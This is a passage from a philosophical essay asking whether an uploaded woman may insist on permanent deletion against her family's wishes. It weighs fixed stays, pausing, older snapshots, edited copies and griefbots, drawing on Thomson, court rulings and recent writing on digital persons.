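In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that you wake up in a hospital bed, connected to an unconscious violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, you alone have the right blood type, and his admirers have kidnapped you so that your kidneys can clean his blood. He will die if you unplug yourself, but the hospital director says he needs you for only nine months. Thomson thinks it would be very kind to stay, but that you don't have to, because a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. She also asks what you would say if he needed you for nine years, or for the rest of your life.

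Marta's relatives need her much less than the violinist needs your kidneys, because they will survive without her. They are also asking for more. You could read or talk to friends while lying next to the violinist, so part of your life would still be your own. Marta's relatives need her mind itself to keep running, so the arrangement takes up her whole life.

The relatives could point out that the violinist's admirers kidnapped you, whereas Marta may have agreed to be uploaded. That matters if she also promised to stay, but even an explicit promise would not normally entitle them to confine her. They could also point out that you would leave the hospital and resume your life, while Marta wants to end hers. Someone who values freedom for what people go on to do with it may therefore find her claim weaker. But Thomson's argument is about what other people may take from you, and it doesn't depend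 on how you would spend the time if they let you go.

The length of the burden matters too. A transfusion takes a few hours, and Wright's order covered only the transfusions needed to save Mrs Jones's life. It lapsed once she was out of danger, and she could then go home with her child, live as she chose and refuse blood the next time. Marta's family, however, has to overrule her every day, and no recovery will end the arrangement. A judge could therefore agree with Wright and still consistently refuse to order that Marta be kept running.

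### A fixed stay for a young child

Thomson allows that a short and easy sacrifice can be morally required. If the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour and it did you no harm, she thinks you ought to let him use them and that refusing would be indecent, though he would still have no right to them. But she treats parents differently from strangers. If a couple take their baby home and do not put it up for adoption, they have accepted responsibility for it, and they can't let it die by withdrawing their support because they now find it difficult. This gives the six-year-old a better claim on Marta than the violinist has on you, although the child would not die without her.

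If Marta were kept running for her child's sake, the obvious period would be until he grows up. The trial judge in Dubreuil's case took a similar approach when he ordered every medical effort to prolong her life until her four children came of age, which for the newborn meant 18 years. For Marta's child, the period would be 12 years, which is far too long to count as a short sacrifice and would confine her for longer than many prison sentences.

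Keeping Marta running might not do the child much good either. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court heard the case of a father who refused to see his young son, even after a lower court threatened him with a fine of up to €25,000. The Constitutional Court accepted that parents have a duty to spend time with their children and that children have a right to it, but ruled that the state should not normally enforce that duty, because contact with a parent who has to be forced into it usually harms the child. Courts can make a reluctant parent pay maintenance, since the money is just as useful when the parent resents paying it. But a court that made the company run Marta's software could not make her an affectionate mother. She might sit in silence, or tell the boy that she is there only because of him.

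A much shorter stay has a better justification, because its purpose would be to hand over her role. In a few months Marta could explain to the child what is going to happen, answer his questions over many conversations, and record messages for later birthdays. Her husband could arrange help and learn what she knows about the boy's fears and routines. Most parents who expect to die would do these things without an order. If Marta refused to, a court could reasonably require her to wait on some strict conditions:

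- The judge finds that the child would benefit from the particular stay proposed, after hearing from someone who represents him and not his father.
- Marta is not in severe distress.
- The end date is fixed at the start, and nobody can extend it.
- She runs no faster than normal speed, so that the stay is no longer for her than for the child.

The independent review of her request could take up to six months anyway. If the handover took place during the review, the child's claim would usually not lengthen her wait.

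The purpose of the six-month stay would be to make sure that the boy was prepared and that someone else had taken over. He may miss his mother just as much when it ends, but that would justify another stay only if the purpose were to spare him grief, which no fixed period can do. If Marta spent the first few weeks refusing to speak to him, the judge should end the stay early, since it would no longer be serving its purpose.

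## Would a pause, a copy or an imitation satisfy both sides?

Any patient could agree to stay for a fixed period, but software makes other compromises possible. The company could pause Marta, delete her and start an older snapshot of her, or replace her with a griefbot. Each option leaves her family with something, but whether it would also satisfy Marta depends on what she is asking for.

### What the request means

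Marta may only want her experience to stop. She may also want to be sure that nobody will ever start her again. Or she may want nobody to use anything made from her, whether a copy of her mind or a chatbot with her voice.

She has asked the company to stop the software and erase every saved copy. Her request goes beyond ending her experience, but it doesn't settle whether her family may build a chatbot from her letters. Her reasons are a better guide to what she would accept. If she is simply tired of living, stopping the software may be enough. If she thinks her life is complete, restarting her in fifty years would spoil it. And if she thinks the dead should not go on taking up their children's time, a griefbot that her daughter talks to every evening would defeat the purpose of her request.

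An assessor can ask her whether she would still mind the files existing if the company stopped her and she could be certain that nobody would ever start her again. If she wouldn't, she wants an end to her experience and a guarantee against restarting, and she is asking for erasure only to get that guarantee.

The company also holds the original scan of Marta's brain. It could use the scan to build a new upload, who would wake up remembering her life until shortly before her death at 70 and nothing since. If Marta wants nobody to start her again, the company would have to delete the scan too.

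### Pausing her

Marta would notice no difference between a pause and deletion, because she would experience nothing in either case. The moral difference is that after a pause, other people can still correct a mistake, but they can also wake her against her will.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, build a legal argument on this difference, though for future AI systems that the law might recognise as persons rather than for uploads. Some experts worry that giving such systems rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon reply that an AI person would plausibly have a fundamental right to continued existence, which would protect it from permanent deletion, but that suspending it would not infringe this right as long as someone preserved its complete state. Suspension would restrict only its liberty, and states may already restrict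 people's liberty if they follow proper procedures, as in quarantine. They compare the suspended system to a person in dreamless sleep, who arguably loses more, because sleepers still age.

A suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. One proposal is therefore to hold regular reviews, at which the government might have to justify continuing the suspension. Each AI person could also choose an agent in advance to represent it while it was unconscious.

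Alexander and Simon want to protect a system that would presumably like to go on existing, but Marta would not. If they are right that she still exists while paused, a pause does not give her what she wants when she asks never to be restarted. She can also waive a right to continued existence, so having that right does not oblige her to exist. But their argument does support a smaller request. The company can restore everything a pause takes away, so even an engineer who thinks that deletion is killing could pause her tonight, and the company has little excuse for refusing if she asks for it.

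A pause would not work as a cooling-off period. If the company paused Marta for ten years and then asked whether she still wanted deletion, she would have had no time to calm down or think about it, because for her the question would come immediately after whatever she said before the pause. She might still answer differently if the world had changed, for instance because engineers had found a fault in her emulation.

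If the pause has no end date, whoever controls the files decides whether she wakes. Her husband might keep a promise to leave her alone, but the files could outlast him. A curious grandchild might start her, or a new owner of the company might sell reunions with her. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone starts her. The chance that nobody has done so after *N* years is 0.99 to the power *N*, which is about 50% after 70 years and 5% after 300. The 1% is invented, but any steady risk accumulates in the same way for as long as the files survive.

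Her family might want to wake her only on special occasions, like the relatives in Muzyka's example who switch an upload on for birthdays. If they ran her for four hours every Christmas, Marta would not experience the months in between, so each Christmas would seem to follow immediately after the last. She would see her relatives age by six years in what felt like a single day, and she would have to repeat her request at every visit.

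An indefinite pause may not be kind to the family either. It would spare Marta's husband the feeling that he had killed her. But he would know he could have her back with one phone call, and would have to decide against it again whenever he missed her. In Boss's example of ambiguous loss, the family of a missing soldier at least doesn't face that choice.

A short pause with a known deletion date would be easier to defend. The family would find out what life was like without her, and the company could still respond if someone discovered a serious mistake. Marta would not experience the delay, so she might well agree to it, as long as her relatives could not use it to cancel the deletion.

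### A right to leave for good

A law could protect Marta better by giving uploads a right to stop permanently and banning anyone from restarting them. Without the ban, someone could load Marta's present state and bring back a person who would object from the first moment to being there.

A ban on reloading minds that had objected would leave a loophole, because the company may hold snapshots from before Marta first asked for deletion, and the woman in those snapshots had not objected. The ban should therefore cover every saved state as well as the original scan.

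Encryption would make this easier to enforce. If the company had always encrypted Marta's scan and snapshots, destroying the secret key would make them all unreadable at once, including any backups it had forgotten. Engineers already erase ordinary data this way. The method works only if nobody has kept an unencrypted copy or a copy of the key. While a court considered her request, the company could split the key between her family and an agent she had chosen, so neither could start a copy alone.

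In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) recommend starting early on institutions for the rights of digital beings, because they expect technology to advance faster than governments can react. An exit right gives legislators a more specific reason to act early, because once families hold readable snapshots at home, no later law can ensure that all of them are deleted.

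### Starting an older copy

Marta's family might propose that the company delete the Marta who asked for deletion and start a snapshot from before she first asked. This looks like a better bargain because her request would be granted and they would still have her.

In some discussions, restoring a backup sounds like a fairly mild misfortune. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a woman called Shriya, who goes parachuting and has to be replaced from a five-month-old backup. The restored Shriya must repeat a knitting course but is otherwise like a video game character returned to a save point. Schwitzgebel asks whether she has lost part of her life or merely forgotten it. He thinks restoring her from a backup made at age five would be much more like death. Sandberg's phrase "partial death" describes the same kind of loss.

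Returning Marta to the day before her first request would remove only eighteen months of her 77 and a half years of experience, or about 2%, but in those months she decided to die and explained why. Her family would be removing that decision on purpose, whereas Shriya loses a knitting course by accident.

A snapshot cannot consent to being started, because it is not conscious until the company runs it. Marta may once have agreed to backups in case of a power failure, but not necessarily to coming back after asking to die. Once the restored Marta was awake, the company would have to tell her that a woman with all her memories, and eighteen months more, had asked for deletion. To hide this, her family would have to lie to her about the date and their own ages.

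A Marta restored from an earlier snapshot might well make the same request. One from the day before she first asked would probably do so quite soon, since few people reach such a decision overnight, while one from her first month as an upload might take years. If the wish grew out of her character and her experience of uploaded life, the restored Marta is likely to develop it too, because she has the same character and would lead much the same life. If a faulty update caused it, she may never develop it, as long as the company doesn't reinstall the update.

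The family could therefore present the older copy as a test of whether the wish is genuine. The result would be informative, but the family would be creating a person as an experiment and waiting to see whether she became desperate. Engineers should look for the faulty update in the logs instead.

Suppose the company went back to the first-month snapshot whenever she persisted in asking to be deleted. If each run went like the original, it would last about seven and a half years, and she would spend the last eighteen months asking. Four runs, including the original, would take thirty years, six of which she would spend asking. If all four are the same woman, the company has repeatedly wiped her memory to overrule her. If they are four different women, it has created three whom it expected to want to die. The practice is wrong either way, so the family cannot justify it with a theory of personal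 identity.

### Whether the last copy is hers to destroy

One argument for keeping a snapshot does not depend on the family's feelings. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) opposes all irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". He thinks such destruction is worse if the thing is valuable, took long to create and is hard to replace. On his view, deleting the last copy of an emulated person should count as murder, because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience. Deleting one of several copies is at worst like damaging property, since someone can restore it. Aaronson sees it as an advantage that this reasoning works even if nobody can tell whether emulations are conscious.

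If Aaronson is right, the company could delete the running Marta without committing murder as long as it kept a copy, but it could erase everything only if his exception applied. Who counts as the "owner" is unclear. The files may legally belong to the company, but Aaronson can hardly mean that it may erase Marta whenever it likes without giving her a say. The exception makes most sense if people own their own minds, in which case it covers her request.

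His concern for what society would lose is a weak reason to refuse her in any case. When a hospital patient refuses a ventilator and dies, her knowledge is lost too, but few people think doctors may keep her alive to preserve it. An older snapshot also lacks everything Marta has thought and said since the company saved it.

Aaronson raises a related puzzle about a climber who makes backups before a dangerous trip, returns safely and finds them an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither. "Neither" seems right if nobody has started them, because the climber is still alive and no backup has begun a separate life. Marta's snapshots are different only because she wants to be shut down too, so erasing them removes the last chance of bringing her back, though that chance belongs to her.

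### Copies that disagree

Once a copy of Marta is running, each of them can decide only for herself. Suppose the company starts an older snapshot while Marta is still asking for deletion, and the copy enjoys her life. The company should delete Marta, as she asked. It must not delete the copy, even though Marta told it to erase every copy, because the copy is a competent person who wants to live. The company wronged Marta by starting the copy, but killing the copy would not undo that wrong.

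This gives the family a motive to act quickly, because if they start a copy before the court rules, they will keep a Marta whatever it decides. The court should forbid new copies as soon as Marta makes her request, with penalties large enough to deter the company. A copy of her present state would not help her relatives anyway, because it would also begin by asking to be deleted.

A second Marta would also cause legal trouble. In an interview with Live Science, Sandberg asked whether a contract would bind both copies of a person, what would happen to a marriage, and whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property. Marta's husband might be married to both versions of her, including the one asking to die.

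The company could try to prevent disagreement by editing the copy to be content. Editing Marta herself would replace her judgement, but editing a copy would leave her wish unchanged and still allow her to be deleted. The copy would have no obvious complaint, since she would be happy and would not have existed without the edit. But Marta would have reason to object, because the company would be using her mind, against her instructions, to make a more convenient replacement.

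If the edited copy kept her memories, she would remember spending eighteen months asking to be deleted and her reasons for asking, but she would not understand why those reasons no longer moved her. She might reach the same conclusion again, and the company would then have to edit her again. If the company also removed those memories, her family would have to keep both the requests and the edit secret from her for as long as she ran. In either case, her husband would always know that she was happy because of a change he had ordered.

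### A griefbot in her place

A griefbot avoids the worst of these problems because nobody has to go on living for the family's sake. It is compatible with Marta's request if she wants her experience to end and not to be restarted, and conflicts with it only if she wants nobody to use anything made from her.

However, the company must not build the bot from her brain state, because a program that reproduced that state closely enough would be another upload, whatever the company called it. Building the bot from letters, recordings and transcripts of her conversations does not carry that risk.

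*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) uses three invented products to explore how services that imitate the dead could go wrong. In one, MaNana, Bianca builds a bot from her late grandmother's messages. After a free trial of the premium version, the bot starts to include advertisements in its replies. One evening, while she is cooking her grandmother's carbonara, it recommends ordering one from a delivery service. She wants to say a proper goodbye to the bot, but the app lets users delete only their own accounts. Another product, Paren't, imitates the dead mother of eight-year-old Sam. It tells him that she will always be there, and later confuses him by describing a meeting in person.

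In the third story, a dying man called Henry uses a service named Stay to prepare a bot for his two adult children without telling them. His son doesn't want it but keeps getting reminders. His daughter finds the daily conversations exhausting, but the company refuses to switch the bot off because Henry paid for twenty years in advance. The bot is a program, but the contract in Marta's case keeps a person running against her own wishes.

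Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that both the person imitated and the people who will use the bot consent. They would restrict the services to adults, which would rule out a bot for Marta's six-year-old. They also recommend that companies have a respectful procedure for retiring a bot on request or after a long period without use.

They do not support a complete ban on imitating dead relatives who never consented, partly because companies would find it hard to verify consent. They suggest asking the family questions instead, such as whether the person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered. This difficulty doesn't arise with an upload like Marta, because the company can ask her. If she says no, her family cannot claim to be unsure of her wishes.

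*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) sets stricter conditions for a griefbot. The person must make an explicit and informed decision while alive, and the bot should use only data that she agreed to provide. It should make clear that it is artificial, and should not simulate new memories or develop beyond the limits she set. Her heirs should be able to revise, pause or retire it. Marta can still meet the timing condition if she decides before her deletion. It is sensible to let heirs pause or retire a griefbot, but the same power over an upload like Marta would let them decide whether she lives.

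Spitale and Germani also discuss Christopher Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident in Arizona. In 2025 his family showed a court an AI-generated video in which he appeared to forgive his killer. Spitale and Germani object that the experience of dying might have changed Pelkey's outlook, and that no data could show how.

Marta's family has the data to build a bot that imitates her, but they may not want to use all of it. A bot built from all her conversations might sometimes ask to be deleted. To get a comforting one, they would have to leave out the last eighteen months, and it would then imitate a Marta who had never wanted to be shut down.

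In *Generative Ghosts* (2025), Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker distinguish between bots that speak as the dead person and bots that speak about them. The second, more modest kind might suit everyone better. Marta might object to a machine that says "I" in her voice, but not to one that tells a grandchild how she met her husband and plays a recording of her telling the story. But relatives who are used to the real Marta would probably find either kind a disappointing substitute.

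An uploaded mother can refuse to let anyone copy her mind. She also has a strong claim to stop a machine from inventing new statements in her voice, because people might take them for her opinions. But she cannot reasonably expect her children to burn the letters she wrote to them or stop imagining what she would have said, because their memories of her are part of their own lives.

### Terms they could agree on

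Under the most promising compromise, the company would still delete Marta, but the family could influence when and how. She would keep running until a fixed date, on conditions she had helped set.

This last period can be much easier for her than it would be for a hospital patient, because the company could pause her whenever her relatives aren't visiting. If they visited for two hours every evening, she would experience only about 15 days in six months. They would have plenty of time with her, and she would be spared most of the waiting. But the visits would follow one another without a gap, and she might want some hours to herself, so she should decide how long she runs each day. The fast Marta could also ask to run at normal speed.

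Running Marta for fewer hours a day makes a short stay easier to accept, but it does not justify imposing a long one. Her family might use the same arithmetic to ask for thirty years at two hours a day, which they could present as a small favour because she would experience only two and a half years. But Marta does not want those two and a half years, and during that time she would probably see her husband die and her children grow old.

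Marta can bargain fairly only if she won't be kept running when the talks fail. Otherwise her family can reject every proposal, and she may accept five more years because the alternative is running indefinitely. If she is deleted by default when the court's deadline passes, her family will have to offer her something she prefers to immediate deletion, such as a chance to make peace with her daughter. A judge who has found her competent should therefore set that default before the negotiations begin. Marta should also be able to choose deletion early if the arrangement becomes unbearable.

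Marta and her relatives could plan the farewell together. Katie Gach and Jed Brubaker, cited by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, suggested that people might treat deleting a dead person's online profile as a community ritual. The idea suits an upload even better, because she can take part. Marta could choose who was there and whether anyone recorded it, and she could tell her relatives what they may make from her letters and recordings. The company could erase her, the snapshots and the scan while the family was still together, so nobody would go home wondering whether a copy remained.

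The table sets each option against the three things that Marta might be asking for.

| Option | Does her experience stop? | Is she safe from restarting? | Does everyone stop using what came from her? | What the relatives get | What wrong remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite pause under the family's control | yes, until someone wakes her | no | not guaranteed | hope, and no final decision | she stays at their mercy |
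| Waking her on special occasions | no | no | no | a few hours with her each year | they overrule her at every visit |
| Deleting her and starting an older snapshot | only if the older Marta is someone else | no | no | Marta without her decision | they undo her choice or create someone likely to repeat it |
| Deleting her and keeping a copy edited to be content | yes, for the Marta who asked | no | no | a cheerful replacement | they use her mind against her instructions |
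| Deleting her and making a griefbot without her permission | yes | yes | no | an imitation | a machine puts words in her mouth |
| Deleting her and making a memorial she has approved | yes | yes | yes, apart from what she allows | stories and recordings | none, if she agreed freely |
| A fixed last period with fewer running hours, then deletion | yes, on the agreed date | yes, after that date | yes, apart from what she allows | time with her and a farewell | none if she agreed freely, or a short confinement if a court imposed it |
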